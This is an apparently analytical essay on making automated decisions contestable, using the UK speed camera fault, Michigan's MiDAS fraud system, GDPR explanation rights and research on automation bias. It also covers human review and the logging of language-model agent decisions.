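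The main difference is what the reviewer receives. Under reviewability, someone usually has to gather information from several stages. Brandes wants the operator to write one self-contained document when it issues the decision, because nobody can tell a later account from an excuse. The single document is much more useful to a person with 28 days to object. But an auditor who wants to know why 154 cameras share a fault needs the records of all four stages, so an operator has to keep both the document and the records.

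Brandes derives ten questions that a record must answer, and most of them match the fields above. Two others are worth adding: what the outcome does not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold. If Hale's record had included the condition "valid only if the sign showed 40 when the car passed", it would have directed the police to the sign log. A note that the supplier had never checked Brandt's arrears against bank data might have made her landlord hesitate.

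A computer can check very little of this. Brandes made 164 faulty copies of three invented records, each with one defect. The basic format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record that had every heading but was useless because its claim, rule, limits and route of challenge were blank. Brandes designed the defects, so these numbers do not predict how often real records fail.

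Stricter checks catch the blanks, but they do not catch false records. Hale's camera record, for example, wrongly gives the limit as 40. Detecting such an error takes a second record, ideally from someone the decision-maker does not control. Visavadia (2025), in *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts*, reports that some drivers exposed the fault with their own dashcam footage. Staff may also falsify records on purpose. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records.

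The paper's best real-world comparison is with online platforms, which must give reasons under EU law when they restrict a user's content. The format of the public database for these statements of reasons covers four of the ten questions fully, two in part and four not at all. Of 25 published statements, only two addressed any of the four uncovered questions in free text. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, so the exact counts are uncertain. On one point, the database also understates what platforms must tell users, because the copy sent to the user must explain how to seek redress.

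An operator needs decision records in more cases than Brandes proposes. Brandes would require one only where neither inspection nor a fixed rule settles the matter, and considers an ordinary event log enough for everything else. But Hale's activation and Brandt's meter switch both looked like plain applications of a rule. A mechanical decision that goes wrong needs a record at least as much as a difficult one, because people are less likely to doubt the mechanical one.

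### From one complaint to a national fault

The camera case also shows the effect of a poor investigation. Auto Express reports that Avon and Somerset Police brought a single case to National Highways in January 2025, and that people at first thought the problem was confined to one location on the M5. National Highways told the Department for Transport in September. Ministers learned on 13 October that the fault was national, and four days later National Highways told its supplier to stop sending the data to police. At the average rate since 2021, another 400 to 500 wrong activations would have occurred in those nine months.

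National Highways later traced the errors to 2021, so the logs it needed in January 2025 probably existed already, but somebody had to compare them for every camera instead of only the one in the complaint. Ames (2026) reports in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* that an independent review by Tracey Westall found ten missed opportunities before the public announcement in December. Westall's explanations include limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, and "voices not heard".

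The government promised to refund fines, remove penalty points and take steps to undo wrongful prosecutions. The official guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, tells drivers to wait until the police contact them, so they don't need to know about the fault to benefit. Other losses are harder to recover. Someone who lost a licence and then a job has to send National Highways evidence of the cost. In the Lords debate, Lord Burnett said that insurers often won't explain why a premium has gone up. Hendy replied that he would expect a comparison of one year's premium with another's to be admissible if the difference was due solely to the points.

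Press reports also mention a much larger number. Visavadia reports that more than 36,000 speeding cases were dropped in 22 police areas. Irwin Mitchell gives the same figure as the number of drivers whose speed awareness courses were cancelled, which fits the official account better. Lightwood gave Parliament no exact total, but described "tens of thousands" of cancelled courses and, separately, thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions that police were discontinuing. If the 36,000 are all courses, the total number of dropped cases is higher.

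The National Police Chiefs' Council told forces to cancel cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them, and on either reading of the figure, most of the 36,000 drivers had probably been speeding. If each case had recorded the limit shown on the sign as well as the limit the camera enforced, the police might have been able to drop the faulty cases and pursue the rest.

National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) announced a new data check for future cases. The cameras would supply extra data so that the police could discard faulty captures, which Visavadia puts at around two a day. But ten months later a minister still described a solution as "undergoing thorough testing", according to Ames's *Speed camera go-slow continues* (2026).

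On 17 November 2026 the government disclosed that the tests had found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, the certification that its *Submission process guidance* lists as a condition for using a camera's records as evidence. National Highways is now ending its arrangement with the supplier to use the cameras for enforcement.

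The second fault is a good reason to keep raw data. The December check looked for only one known mismatch, so a stored "pass" cannot show whether the new fault affected a driver. Investigators need the original times, speeds and limits to check for problems that nobody had thought of when the camera activated.

### Language models and agents

Two identical cameras with the same settings should treat Hale's car in the same way. A language model can give two different answers to the same question, and its answer depends on text that may no longer exist when a reviewer looks for it. For each decision that a model makes or prepares, the operator should save:

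- the full prompt, including its own standing instructions and the earlier conversation;
- the text of every document the model retrieved, because a link may later lead to a newer version;
- every tool call, with the values the agent sent and the reply it got;
- the exact model version, with its date and settings;
- the complete output, and any approval by a person.

If several agents share the work, they also need a common case number. Otherwise a reviewer may find the letter one agent sent but not the search another agent based it on.

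Even with all of this, re-running the case may not reproduce the decision. Models usually generate text partly at random, and even when the operator turns this off, small differences in how a data centre groups its calculations can change the result. The provider may also have replaced the model, as happened between March and April in the tests by Simpson, Kozak and Doake.

Repeated runs are still informative if the original model is available. Suppose a reviewer runs a refused claim 20 times and gets 14 refusals and six approvals. The mixed results show that the refusal depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for an official to decide the claim afresh, but they do not establish whether the claimant was entitled.

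A model's explanation of its decision can be plausible without describing what caused the decision, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as the rest of its text. Suppose an agent refuses housing benefit and writes that the claimant's savings are above the limit. The cause could have been an outdated guidance document among the search results. A reviewer can test the explanation by lowering the savings below the limit in the saved prompt and running it again several times. If the refusals continue at the same rate, the savings probably did not cause them. The operator should keep the explanation but label it as the model's output, and separately record the legal reasons it adopts for the decision.

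A decision is easier to reconstruct if the model does not apply the rule. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a separate layer that takes a request, removes the options that written policies forbid, and chooses among the rest. The layer stores the policy versions, the circumstances at the time and the rejected options. In tests on a public library of software policies, the prototype matched the published verdict in all 42 cases that it could express. Its records were enough to answer six audit questions, compared with two for an ordinary log, and to derive every decision again.

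Chernov chose the six questions, and the tests did not measure how the system generates or ranks options, where a language model would probably be used. The division of labour is still sensible. A benefits office could use a model to extract the savings figure from a bank statement and a fixed rule to compare that figure with the legal limit. A reviewer could then repeat the comparison exactly and check the figure against the statement.

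### How long to keep the records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The postponement to December 2027 covers all three articles. The articles don't specify a decision record, since Article 12 mostly describes what the logs are for and lets the provider choose which fields to record.

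The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been far too short for the cameras. The 2,650 errors go back at least four years, and nearly five if they began in January 2021. If National Highways had kept only the last six months of logs when it stopped sending data to police, it could have identified roughly 300 of them. The other drivers would have kept their fines and points, because nobody could have shown which activations were wrong. The Act does not apply in England, but an operator that keeps logs for only the minimum period would have the same problem.

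A better period follows from three lengths of time:

retention = max(D, A) + R

Here D is how long it takes for nearly all errors to be found, A is how long someone can still challenge the decision or use it against the person, and R is how long an investigation takes. For the cameras, D is about five years. A is at least four years, because penalty points for speeding stay on a British driving record for that long. Allowing a year for the investigation brings the period to six years, which is close to what the government needed when it told National Highways to search back to 2019.

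D, the time an error takes to surface, is hard to estimate from an operator's own history. An operator that deletes records after a year will rarely confirm an error older than that, so errors will appear to surface quickly in its statistics. It should also use evidence from similar systems elsewhere, and extend the retention period if people are still reporting errors in decisions whose records are nearly due for deletion. It should suspend deletion for any case in dispute and for all cases that a newly discovered fault may have affected.

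The objection to long retention is that it builds a store of sensitive data, mostly about people who had no problem. Records of six million camera activations show where and when particular cars were on the road, yet fewer than one in 2,000 of those activations was wrong because of the known fault. European and British data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and possible future usefulness is not a sufficient purpose. Storage costs are no reason to delete the essential fields, because six million records of two kilobytes each take up only 12 gigabytes.

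Operators can reduce the risk by separating the data. The logs of when signs and cameras changed limits contain no personal information, so National Highways could keep them indefinitely. Operators could keep the time, place, speed and limit of each activation for six years under a case number. They would store the link between that number and the driver separately, and staff could access it only to investigate a fault or correct a case. Operators could delete photographs much sooner, once the time for disputing the driver's identity has passed.

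Under this arrangement, anyone who holds both stores can still put the data back together, and an operator that loses the link between them can identify the mistaken penalties but not the people who paid them. The operator also has to keep corrected false flags out of the systems that make new decisions, because the record of an old mistake may cause another.

Agents' logs need more protection than the cameras' logs because they can contain whole medical letters, bank statements and passwords that the agent used to open another system. The operator should remove passwords before storing the logs, encrypt the rest, record who reads them and protect them from later alteration. It should also tell people before it deletes a record they may still need. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people ask an operator to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim, but few people will know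 to ask.

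## Telling people what was decided and how to challenge it

A decision record may contain everything a reviewer needs to find an error, but often only the affected person knows there is one. Lena Brandt knew she had paid her electricity bill, but was unaware that her supplier's ledger showed no payment. The staff who could see the ledger had no reason to doubt it. She needed notice of what the ledger showed while she still had time to correct it.

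### What Memphis did not tell its customers

In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that a city utility must hear billing disputes before cutting customers off, and also ruled on what the utility must tell them. Mary Craft had missed work several times to ask the utility's staff why she was getting two bills. One employee simply told her that she had to pay the second. The utility said it had a dispute procedure, in which credit counsellors could refer a customer to managers and finally to the board. It had handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973, but one of its officers conceded that it had never sent customers a description of the procedure.

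The utility's "final notice" told customers to pay by a certain date or lose their service. Many also got a flyer offering help if they had difficulty paying, but this was little use to customers who did not owe the money. The court held that a notice must also tell customers that they can dispute the bill. It should include the place, the hours and the person to contact.

Three dissenting judges thought homeowners already know how to complain about a bill. The majority replied that the notices went to thousands of people with very different levels of education and experience, whose health could depend on the service. Craft's own experience is perhaps the better answer, because she knew how to complain and did so repeatedly, but nobody told her who had the power to correct the bill.

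While the case was under way, the utility rewrote its notice, at the trial court's suggestion, to tell customers which staff could discuss and adjust a disputed bill. Two years after the ruling, Graves (1980), the lawyer who had argued the utility's side and lost, explained the ruling to other cities in *Termination Procedures and the Due Process Clause as Applied to Municipal Utilities*, and the publisher attached the new notices as guidance.

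### Two notices for one meter switch

The table shows two notices that Brandt's supplier could have sent on 31 March. Each column, read from top to bottom, is a complete notice.

| What the person needs | Poor notice | Good notice |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and when it takes effect | We have changed your payment method. | On 28 April we will switch your meter to prepayment. After that, your power will go off whenever your credit runs out. |
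| The data and their source | Our records show a problem with your account. | Our payment ledger shows no payment for your €140 bill, due on 3 March. We have not compared the ledger with our bank's list of transfers. |
| The rule | This is in line with our terms and conditions. | Clause 12 of your contract lets us switch a meter when a customer has owed more than €100 for 28 days. |
| The reason in this case | Your account is in arrears. | Our program found that you have owed €140 for 28 days. Nobody has looked at your case yet. |
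| Evidence that would change the outcome | | A bank statement or receipt for the payment. Please also tell us if anyone at home is under two, seriously ill or dependent on medical equipment. |
| The route | You may submit a formal objection. | Call our disputes team on 555 0100, Monday to Saturday, 8 am to 8 pm. They can cancel the switch, and a phone call counts as an objection. If you disagree with their answer, you can go to the energy ombudsman free of charge. |
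| The deadline | You have 28 days. | Please call by 27 April. If you have a good reason for calling later, we will still look at your case. |
| What happens meanwhile | | Your power stays on as usual until we have answered you, and we will not report the debt to anyone. |

With the poor notice, Brandt could only object that she didn't know of any arrears, even though every sentence in it is defensible and it mentions a right to object. The good notice identifies the payment recorded as missing. Since she transferred €140 on 3 March, she can see at once that the ledger is wrong.

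It also prevents the mistake that cost her the appeal, because it counts a phone call as an objection.

If a company has to admit in every notice that it has not checked its own bank records, it may prefer to check them.

The good notice still fits on one page. HMRC tried to ask and explain everything at once in its Child Benefit letter, which ran to 14 pages. Details such as the software version belong in the decision record, and a case number on the notice lets the person or an adviser ask for them.

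### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Even a clear notice is useless if nobody reads it. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and penalise benefit fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked.

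MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the program spread it evenly over 13 weeks, so a person who had earned money before losing a job could appear to have worked while claiming. It recorded Khadija Cole as earning $733.45 every week for three months.

The program then sent people a questionnaire that did not clearly explain what the agency suspected. They had to state whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The program treated anyone who chose "I needed the money" as having committed fraud, even if they had denied intentionally giving false information. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they didn't reply in time, MiDAS classified them by default as having deliberately lied.

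The agency then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and often different case numbers. In one, it explained why it thought it had paid too much. In the other, it accused the person of fraud without explaining why it thought the error was intentional. The person had 30 days to appeal, and neither notice mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. After the 30 days, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages, plus interest of 1 per cent a month and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

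Many people never saw any of this. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it often contacted people who had found work long before. People who had chosen electronic contact got an email that asked them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. When letters came back undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending mail to the same address.

Teddy Broe, whose case reached the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), was one of the people who missed the notices. The agency had posted its July 2014 decision to an online account he no longer used. He appealed in April 2015, and in May the agency took his tax refunds. It rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered, decided in his favour in November and returned the money.

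Some people could have seen the notices. Someone opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. Differences in whether people had a chance to see the notices were one reason the federal court refused to let about 67,000 people sue as a group. But ignoring an email is not evidence of fraud, and when the agency re-examined its decisions, staff overturned every fraud finding that rested only on a failure to respond.

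### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known error rate is 93 per cent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it for the cases the state had reviewed by then, and the Associated Press (2017) attributed it to Sander Levin, a member of Congress. It probably applies to the roughly 22,000 cases decided by computer. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with legislature* (2017) reports that the review of those cases ended in late 2016. The figure is still cited, for example in an explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

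The rate was lower in the full review, which covered more cases. The table uses the percentages in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) to calculate how many findings the agency reversed.

| Who decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
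| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The agency counted another 4,955 cases that people had resolved through appeals, about one in 14 of the total. In the rest, the agency treated its finding as final once the 30 days had passed. A later review overturned about 44,100 of those findings.

These are error rates for findings of fraud. The state says that in most of the reversed cases the person had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. These people may still have owed the overpayment, but not the penalty, which was usually several times larger. In other cases the person had not been overpaid, because they had earned the wages in different weeks.

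The number of people is also uncertain. The federal court mentions 67,740 individuals, based on a state spreadsheet, but the state counts 49,910 people, some with several cases. The reviewed and appealed cases add up to 67,739, so the court's figure is probably a count of cases.

A second deadline then excluded many affected people from compensation. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that the class could include only people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. That was six months before Grant Bauserman, the lead claimant, filed the suit, and 17 months after MiDAS began. The time limit for suing applied even to people who might not have known they had been accused.

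The US Labor Department's 2015 report on MiDAS criticised the agency for not tracking undeliverable emails and not systematically checking whether people had opened their accounts. An operator that does both can start the response period when the notice arrives. If a letter comes back or nobody opens the account, the operator should try another channel and give the person the full period again. The email about the notice should say that the person may lose money or a service, and give the deadline for responding. The operator can leave the word "fraud" for the notice, in case someone else reads the email.

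### What EU and UK law require

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too weak.

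The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

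To use this right, someone in Brandt's position has to ask for the explanation, and the supplier normally has a month to reply. The ruling therefore gives more guidance on how to answer a request than on what to put in the first notice.

UK law is stricter on this point because Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the operator to provide information about the decision without waiting for a request. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the duty in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The operator must explain how it reached the particular decision and what the actual impact is, and repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. It must also explain how to comment on the decision, get a person to review it and contest it. The draft says this explanation should come with the decision.

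Under the draft, operators should tell the person which factors contributed to the decision, whether the system profiled them and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. Brandt's poor notice would not meet this standard. For a loan, the person might need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

However, the draft does not specifically ask for a deadline or a statement of whether the service continues during the dispute. It gives the operator a month to respond to a challenge, and up to two more months if the case is complex. The 31 March 2026 version was still a draft, so an operator should look for a final text before relying on its wording.

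### What a counterfactual explanation leaves out

The Court of Justice's suggestion resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change in the person's data that would have led to a different outcome. Brandt's could read, "If you had paid €40 by 31 March, we would not have switched your meter." Such an explanation is short and easy to understand, and a company can generate one without revealing how its model works.

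Learning what would have changed a decision can sometimes give a person a strong reason to challenge it. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white, which is enough to demand a review.

But a counterfactual starts from the data on file, whether or not they are true. Brandt might read hers as an instruction and pay €40 she does not owe. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, in which people accept a decision as correct and change their circumstances, from contesting a decision because it is wrong. Counterfactuals are much better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision.

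The operator also chooses which counterfactual to send. Many can be true at once, so an operator that wants to avoid a challenge can pick a harmless one. Huang and Grote point out that changing an applicant's race or sex alone might make no difference, while changing both would. To rule out discrimination on five characteristics, an operator would have to test 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1).

In their paper of May 2026, Freiesleben and colleagues therefore argue that people need four other things.

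The first is the recorded values, which are the data the system used about the person. If the person proves that a value is wrong and the corrected value would reverse the result, the operator can defend the decision only by questioning its own model.

People also need a way to test alternative inputs to see whether a correction would change the decision, since correcting a wrong income might change it even if correcting a wrong address would not. Huang and Grote suggest allowing a limited number of tests and having a caseworker help choose them, because people often don't know which facts about themselves are relevant.

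Freiesleben and colleagues also want operators to reveal whether equally good models disagree about the person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose an agency trains ten such models, and seven flag a claimant as a likely fraud while three do not. If the flag is justified, three models are wrong, and if it is not, seven are. Either way, a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this claimant. In general, the minimum is

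θ = min(share that flag, share that do not)

A model is "wrong" here if its answer differs from the one that the true probability of fraud, given the data, would support. The calculation assumes that the data are correct and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. A result of 30 per cent is a good reason to look at the case again, but it doesn't show which models are right. Agreement among models is even less informative when the data are false, since a hundred models relying on Brandt's ledger would all have shown her to be in debt.

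Finally, people need the chance to add information the system did not use. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a health model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. The model has no field for thalassaemia, and a person has to decide how much it matters.

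Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all four. The case is strongest for adding information, because Article 22 expressly lets people express their point of view. It is weakest for disagreement between models, where it rests largely on a recital about minimising errors, and recitals do not create rights by themselves.

### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

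Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their proposals could be expensive, because an operator would have to train several models to the same standard and consider whatever evidence people send in. But they argue that the right to contest a decision is meaningless without this information, and that an operator that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

That reply is convincing for the recorded values, which the operator already holds and can print in the notice at little cost. Those values would probably have been enough for Brandt and Cole, who could have recognised a missing payment or an invented weekly wage. The reply is less convincing for training ten models, which would be pointless for a fixed rule and may be excessive for a small operator. Poor notices can also be expensive. The ICO warns that unclear information leads to unnecessary challenges, and Michigan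 had to review 62,784 cases and refund more than $20.8 million.

People who know how a system decides might game it by arranging their affairs to get the result they want. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are usually better placed to do this, so openness could increase inequality. The risk is real for a fraud score, because a dishonest claimant with unlimited tests would learn which answers avoid a flag. The operator can reduce this risk by having a caseworker run the tests and by verifying any new evidence. Showing people their own data after a decision is much less risky, since Brandt, for example, could not invent a transfer that the bank's records would confirm.

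Trade secrets are also a reason to limit testing, because someone who can query a model often enough may be able to copy it or infer private facts about other people. Limits reduce that risk, but they also make an honest person less likely to find an error. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the affected person may see.

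Some critics would abandon individual explanations and have independent institutions test models for safety, much as regulators test medicines. Huang and Grote object that this would take away people's ability to act for themselves. The two approaches also catch different errors. Testers might have found the fault that dropped the zero from Brandt's payment reference, but until they did, the supplier depended on her to say that she had paid.

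## Giving a human reviewer the power and time to change the outcome

When Lena Brandt phoned her supplier on 3 April, the employee who answered saw the same missing €140 that the program had found. He could not open the bank's list of transfers or switch a meter back, so he could not have changed the decision even if he had believed her. He asked her to send her bank statement and opened a ticket.

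### Involvement before the decision and review after it

In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO distinguishes human involvement from "human intervention", its term for human review. Involvement comes before the decision and determines whether the decision counts as solely automated, while intervention comes afterwards and only if the affected person asks for it.

Review is still needed when an official has been carefully involved in a decision. She may weigh the file properly and still be wrong, because the evidence that would have changed her mind arrives only after the person affected has read the refusal. An operator that offers a review of every adverse decision, not only solely automated ones, also avoids arguing about which decisions UK law covers.

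The draft asks for five things:

- authority to alter the decision, which at Brandt's supplier means cancelling the debt and switching the meter back without asking the billing department;
- access to the original facts, so that the reviewer sees the bank's payment file as well as the balance calculated from it;
- training in what the system can and cannot do, including its risk of bias;
- attention to new evidence, such as Brandt's bank statement;
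- a record of how the reviewer examined the decision.

Software has to let officials use the discretion the law gives them. In 2022 Australia gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody updated the largely automated system to match, and it kept freezing payments incorrectly for more than two years.

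Some operators already check a random sample of decisions and may not realise that this is insufficient. The ICO's draft rules out spot checks as a form of intervention because the affected person must be able to start the review. When Brandt's supplier checked 300 of the month's 6,000 proposed meter switches, each customer had a one in 20 chance of being in the sample. The check produced a useful estimate of the error rate but did not help customers outside the sample.

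The draft gives an operator up to a month to answer a challenge, but the operator must still act without undue delay. An operator that wants the two-month extension must tell the person within the first month and explain why it needs more time. People can comment on a decision, ask for a human and contest the result in a single message. The month began with Brandt's call and ended on 3 May, so the supplier's letter of 5 May was late, and it still did not answer whether she had paid.

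### From the first call to the corrected record

The operator should count the review deadline from the day the person first objects, in whatever form. The employee who receives the objection can sort the case by asking what the person has lost or is about to lose, and when. If the power is off, or a job or a home is at risk within days, a reviewer should look at the case the same day. Ten working days is reasonable for a loss that builds up over weeks, such as a reduced benefit, and everything else can wait for up to a month. The employee should not sort cases by the amount in dispute, because that would put Brandt's €140 near the bottom.

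In urgent cases, the employee on the telephone should also be able to pause the adverse effect without judging who is right. For Brandt, that means returning the meter to credit, stopping debt collection and telling the credit reference agency that she disputes the debt. Some people will object only to gain time, but they gain no more than the length of the review, so a supplier worried about this has a good reason to review faster. It can also refuse a second pause over the same debt unless the customer sends something new.

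The reviewer should have taken no part in the decision and should establish the facts again from the original sources. In Brandt's case, that means checking whether and when she paid the €140, and whether the contract allowed the supplier to switch her meter. The reviewer shouldn't start by asking whether the program followed its rule, because it will have done so even if those facts were wrong.

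The reasons must address the evidence the person sent. If the person sent a bank statement, the reply "We have checked our records and they are correct" does not address it. If the reviewer keeps the decision, the letter should explain why the evidence did not change it and say where the person can appeal.

Finally, the reviewer has to correct the data that caused the decision. If the reviewer only writes off Brandt's €140, the money stays in a stranger's account, the payment program drops the zero again next month, and in May her meter switches back to prepayment. The reviewer should move the payment to the right account, report the fault to the engineers and block automatic action against Brandt until they fix it.

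### Whether the reviewer should see the system's output first

People who see a recommendation before they have formed a view may simply adopt it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite contrary evidence. The obvious precaution is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's output.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Some recorded a provisional finding before they saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's finding at once. Those who recorded their own finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a provisional finding took no extra time overall.

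Deciding before seeing the system's answer therefore makes people rely on it less, but does not make them better at telling when it is wrong. This may not be worthwhile for routine decisions if the system is usually right. It is more useful in a review, because the person who requested the review has given a reason to doubt the system and wants an opinion that does not depend on it. The reviewer should read the original facts and that person's evidence, write down a provisional answer, and only then open the score and its explanation. The reviewer will already know that the system decided against the person, but does not need to see a 97 per cent confidence score before writing that answer.

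The reviewer still has to look at the output at some point. In Michigan, an official who checked Khadija Cole's claim without seeing the program's weekly figures would not have known that those figures were made up.

### What experiments on human oversight have found

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with signs that it might be wrong. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. This is only weakly reassuring, because people may still defer too much to both.

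A larger experiment for the European Commission's research centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a concern for any operator whose reviewers report to the department that made the decision.

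Training alone may not help much either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but the researchers planted errors in the advice one group received on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent and the other 85 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The experiment was small, and diagnosis differs from deciding a benefit claim, but the doctors had the kind of training that the ICO recommends.

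The best evidence for oversight comes from a technical fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline used a program that scored the risk to each child, and for a time the fault made it display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff followed the program's recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong. The staff had their own information, including what the caller had told them.

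*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. But where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination did better than either alone.

None of these five studies tested a review that the affected person had requested. In a requested review, the person has pointed to a possible error and often sent evidence of it, which is help that most of the studies' participants lacked. The Allegheny result suggests that this should help reviewers a good deal. An operator could test this inference cheaply by adding cases with known errors to its reviewers' queue.

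### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, as much of the experimental evidence shows. He also argued that the policies therefore give false reassurance, which lets governments adopt faulty systems they could not otherwise defend and blame front-line employees when something goes wrong.

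Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan before the agency could start.

One reply is that people in these systems do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several roles, including giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity and keeping the system going when it breaks down. They want lawmakers to specify which role they intend, since an employee who is good at listening may be poor at spotting a miscalibrated score. Another reply is that staff in Allegheny County did catch errors when they had the information to do so.

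Green's first argument applies mainly to human involvement before the decision. It is persuasive about the employee who approves 300 meter switches in 50 minutes, but less so about a reviewer with a bank statement, 45 minutes and the power to cancel the debt. His second argument also applies to review afterwards. A minister can defend a bad system by pointing to the right of review as easily as by pointing to the official who signs the letters, and most people who receive a wrong decision never ask for a review. Operators should apply Green's test before they automate a decision, and also offer a proper review.

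### Reviewers of aged care decisions in Australia

Critics in Australia say that someone who reviews an automated assessment of an older or disabled person can only order another automated assessment. The aged care legislation gives reviewers more power than that, though perhaps not much more.

An assessor who visits an older person enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and a rules-based algorithm converts them into a level of funding for care at home. Assessors used to be able to override the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at* reports that the government decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove this power, and that the change took effect on 1 November 2025. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) shows that programs also decide how urgent a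 case is and allocate the available places.

Under the Australian Government's *Aged Care Act 2024*, a person who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask for reconsideration. The head of the department (the "System Governor") must reconsider the case personally or give it to an official who took no part in the decision. The reviewer can affirm, vary or replace the decision. For residential care, the reviewer must first arrange a new assessment and take it into account, but the Act does not require this for care at home. The critics' claim is therefore wrong about the formal powers.

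The Act requires the System Governor to set the level by the method that the rules prescribe, and a reviewer's decision takes effect as if the System Governor had made it under the same section. If the assessor recorded that a man can wash himself when he cannot, the reviewer can correct the answer and the level may rise. But if the reviewer accepts every answer and still thinks the formula gives the man too little help, then on a natural reading the reviewer has no legal basis for choosing a higher level.

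The separate power to replace an automated decision has the same limit. It applies only if the program's action was "not correct", and a program that accurately applies a bad formula has acted correctly. This is why *Automating administrative processes*, a guide to the Act from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, can say that the System Governor can always override an incorrect automated action, while assessors complain that they cannot change a result they consider clinically wrong.

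Two other provisions weaken the review. The notice of a funding level must explain how to ask for reconsideration, but the Act does not require it to give reasons, although it does require them in a notice about priority. If the reviewer has not answered within 90 days, the Act treats the decision as affirmed. The person can then go to a tribunal, although nobody may have looked at the case. In the Home Office's service for landlords, by contrast, a delay counts in the applicant's favour.

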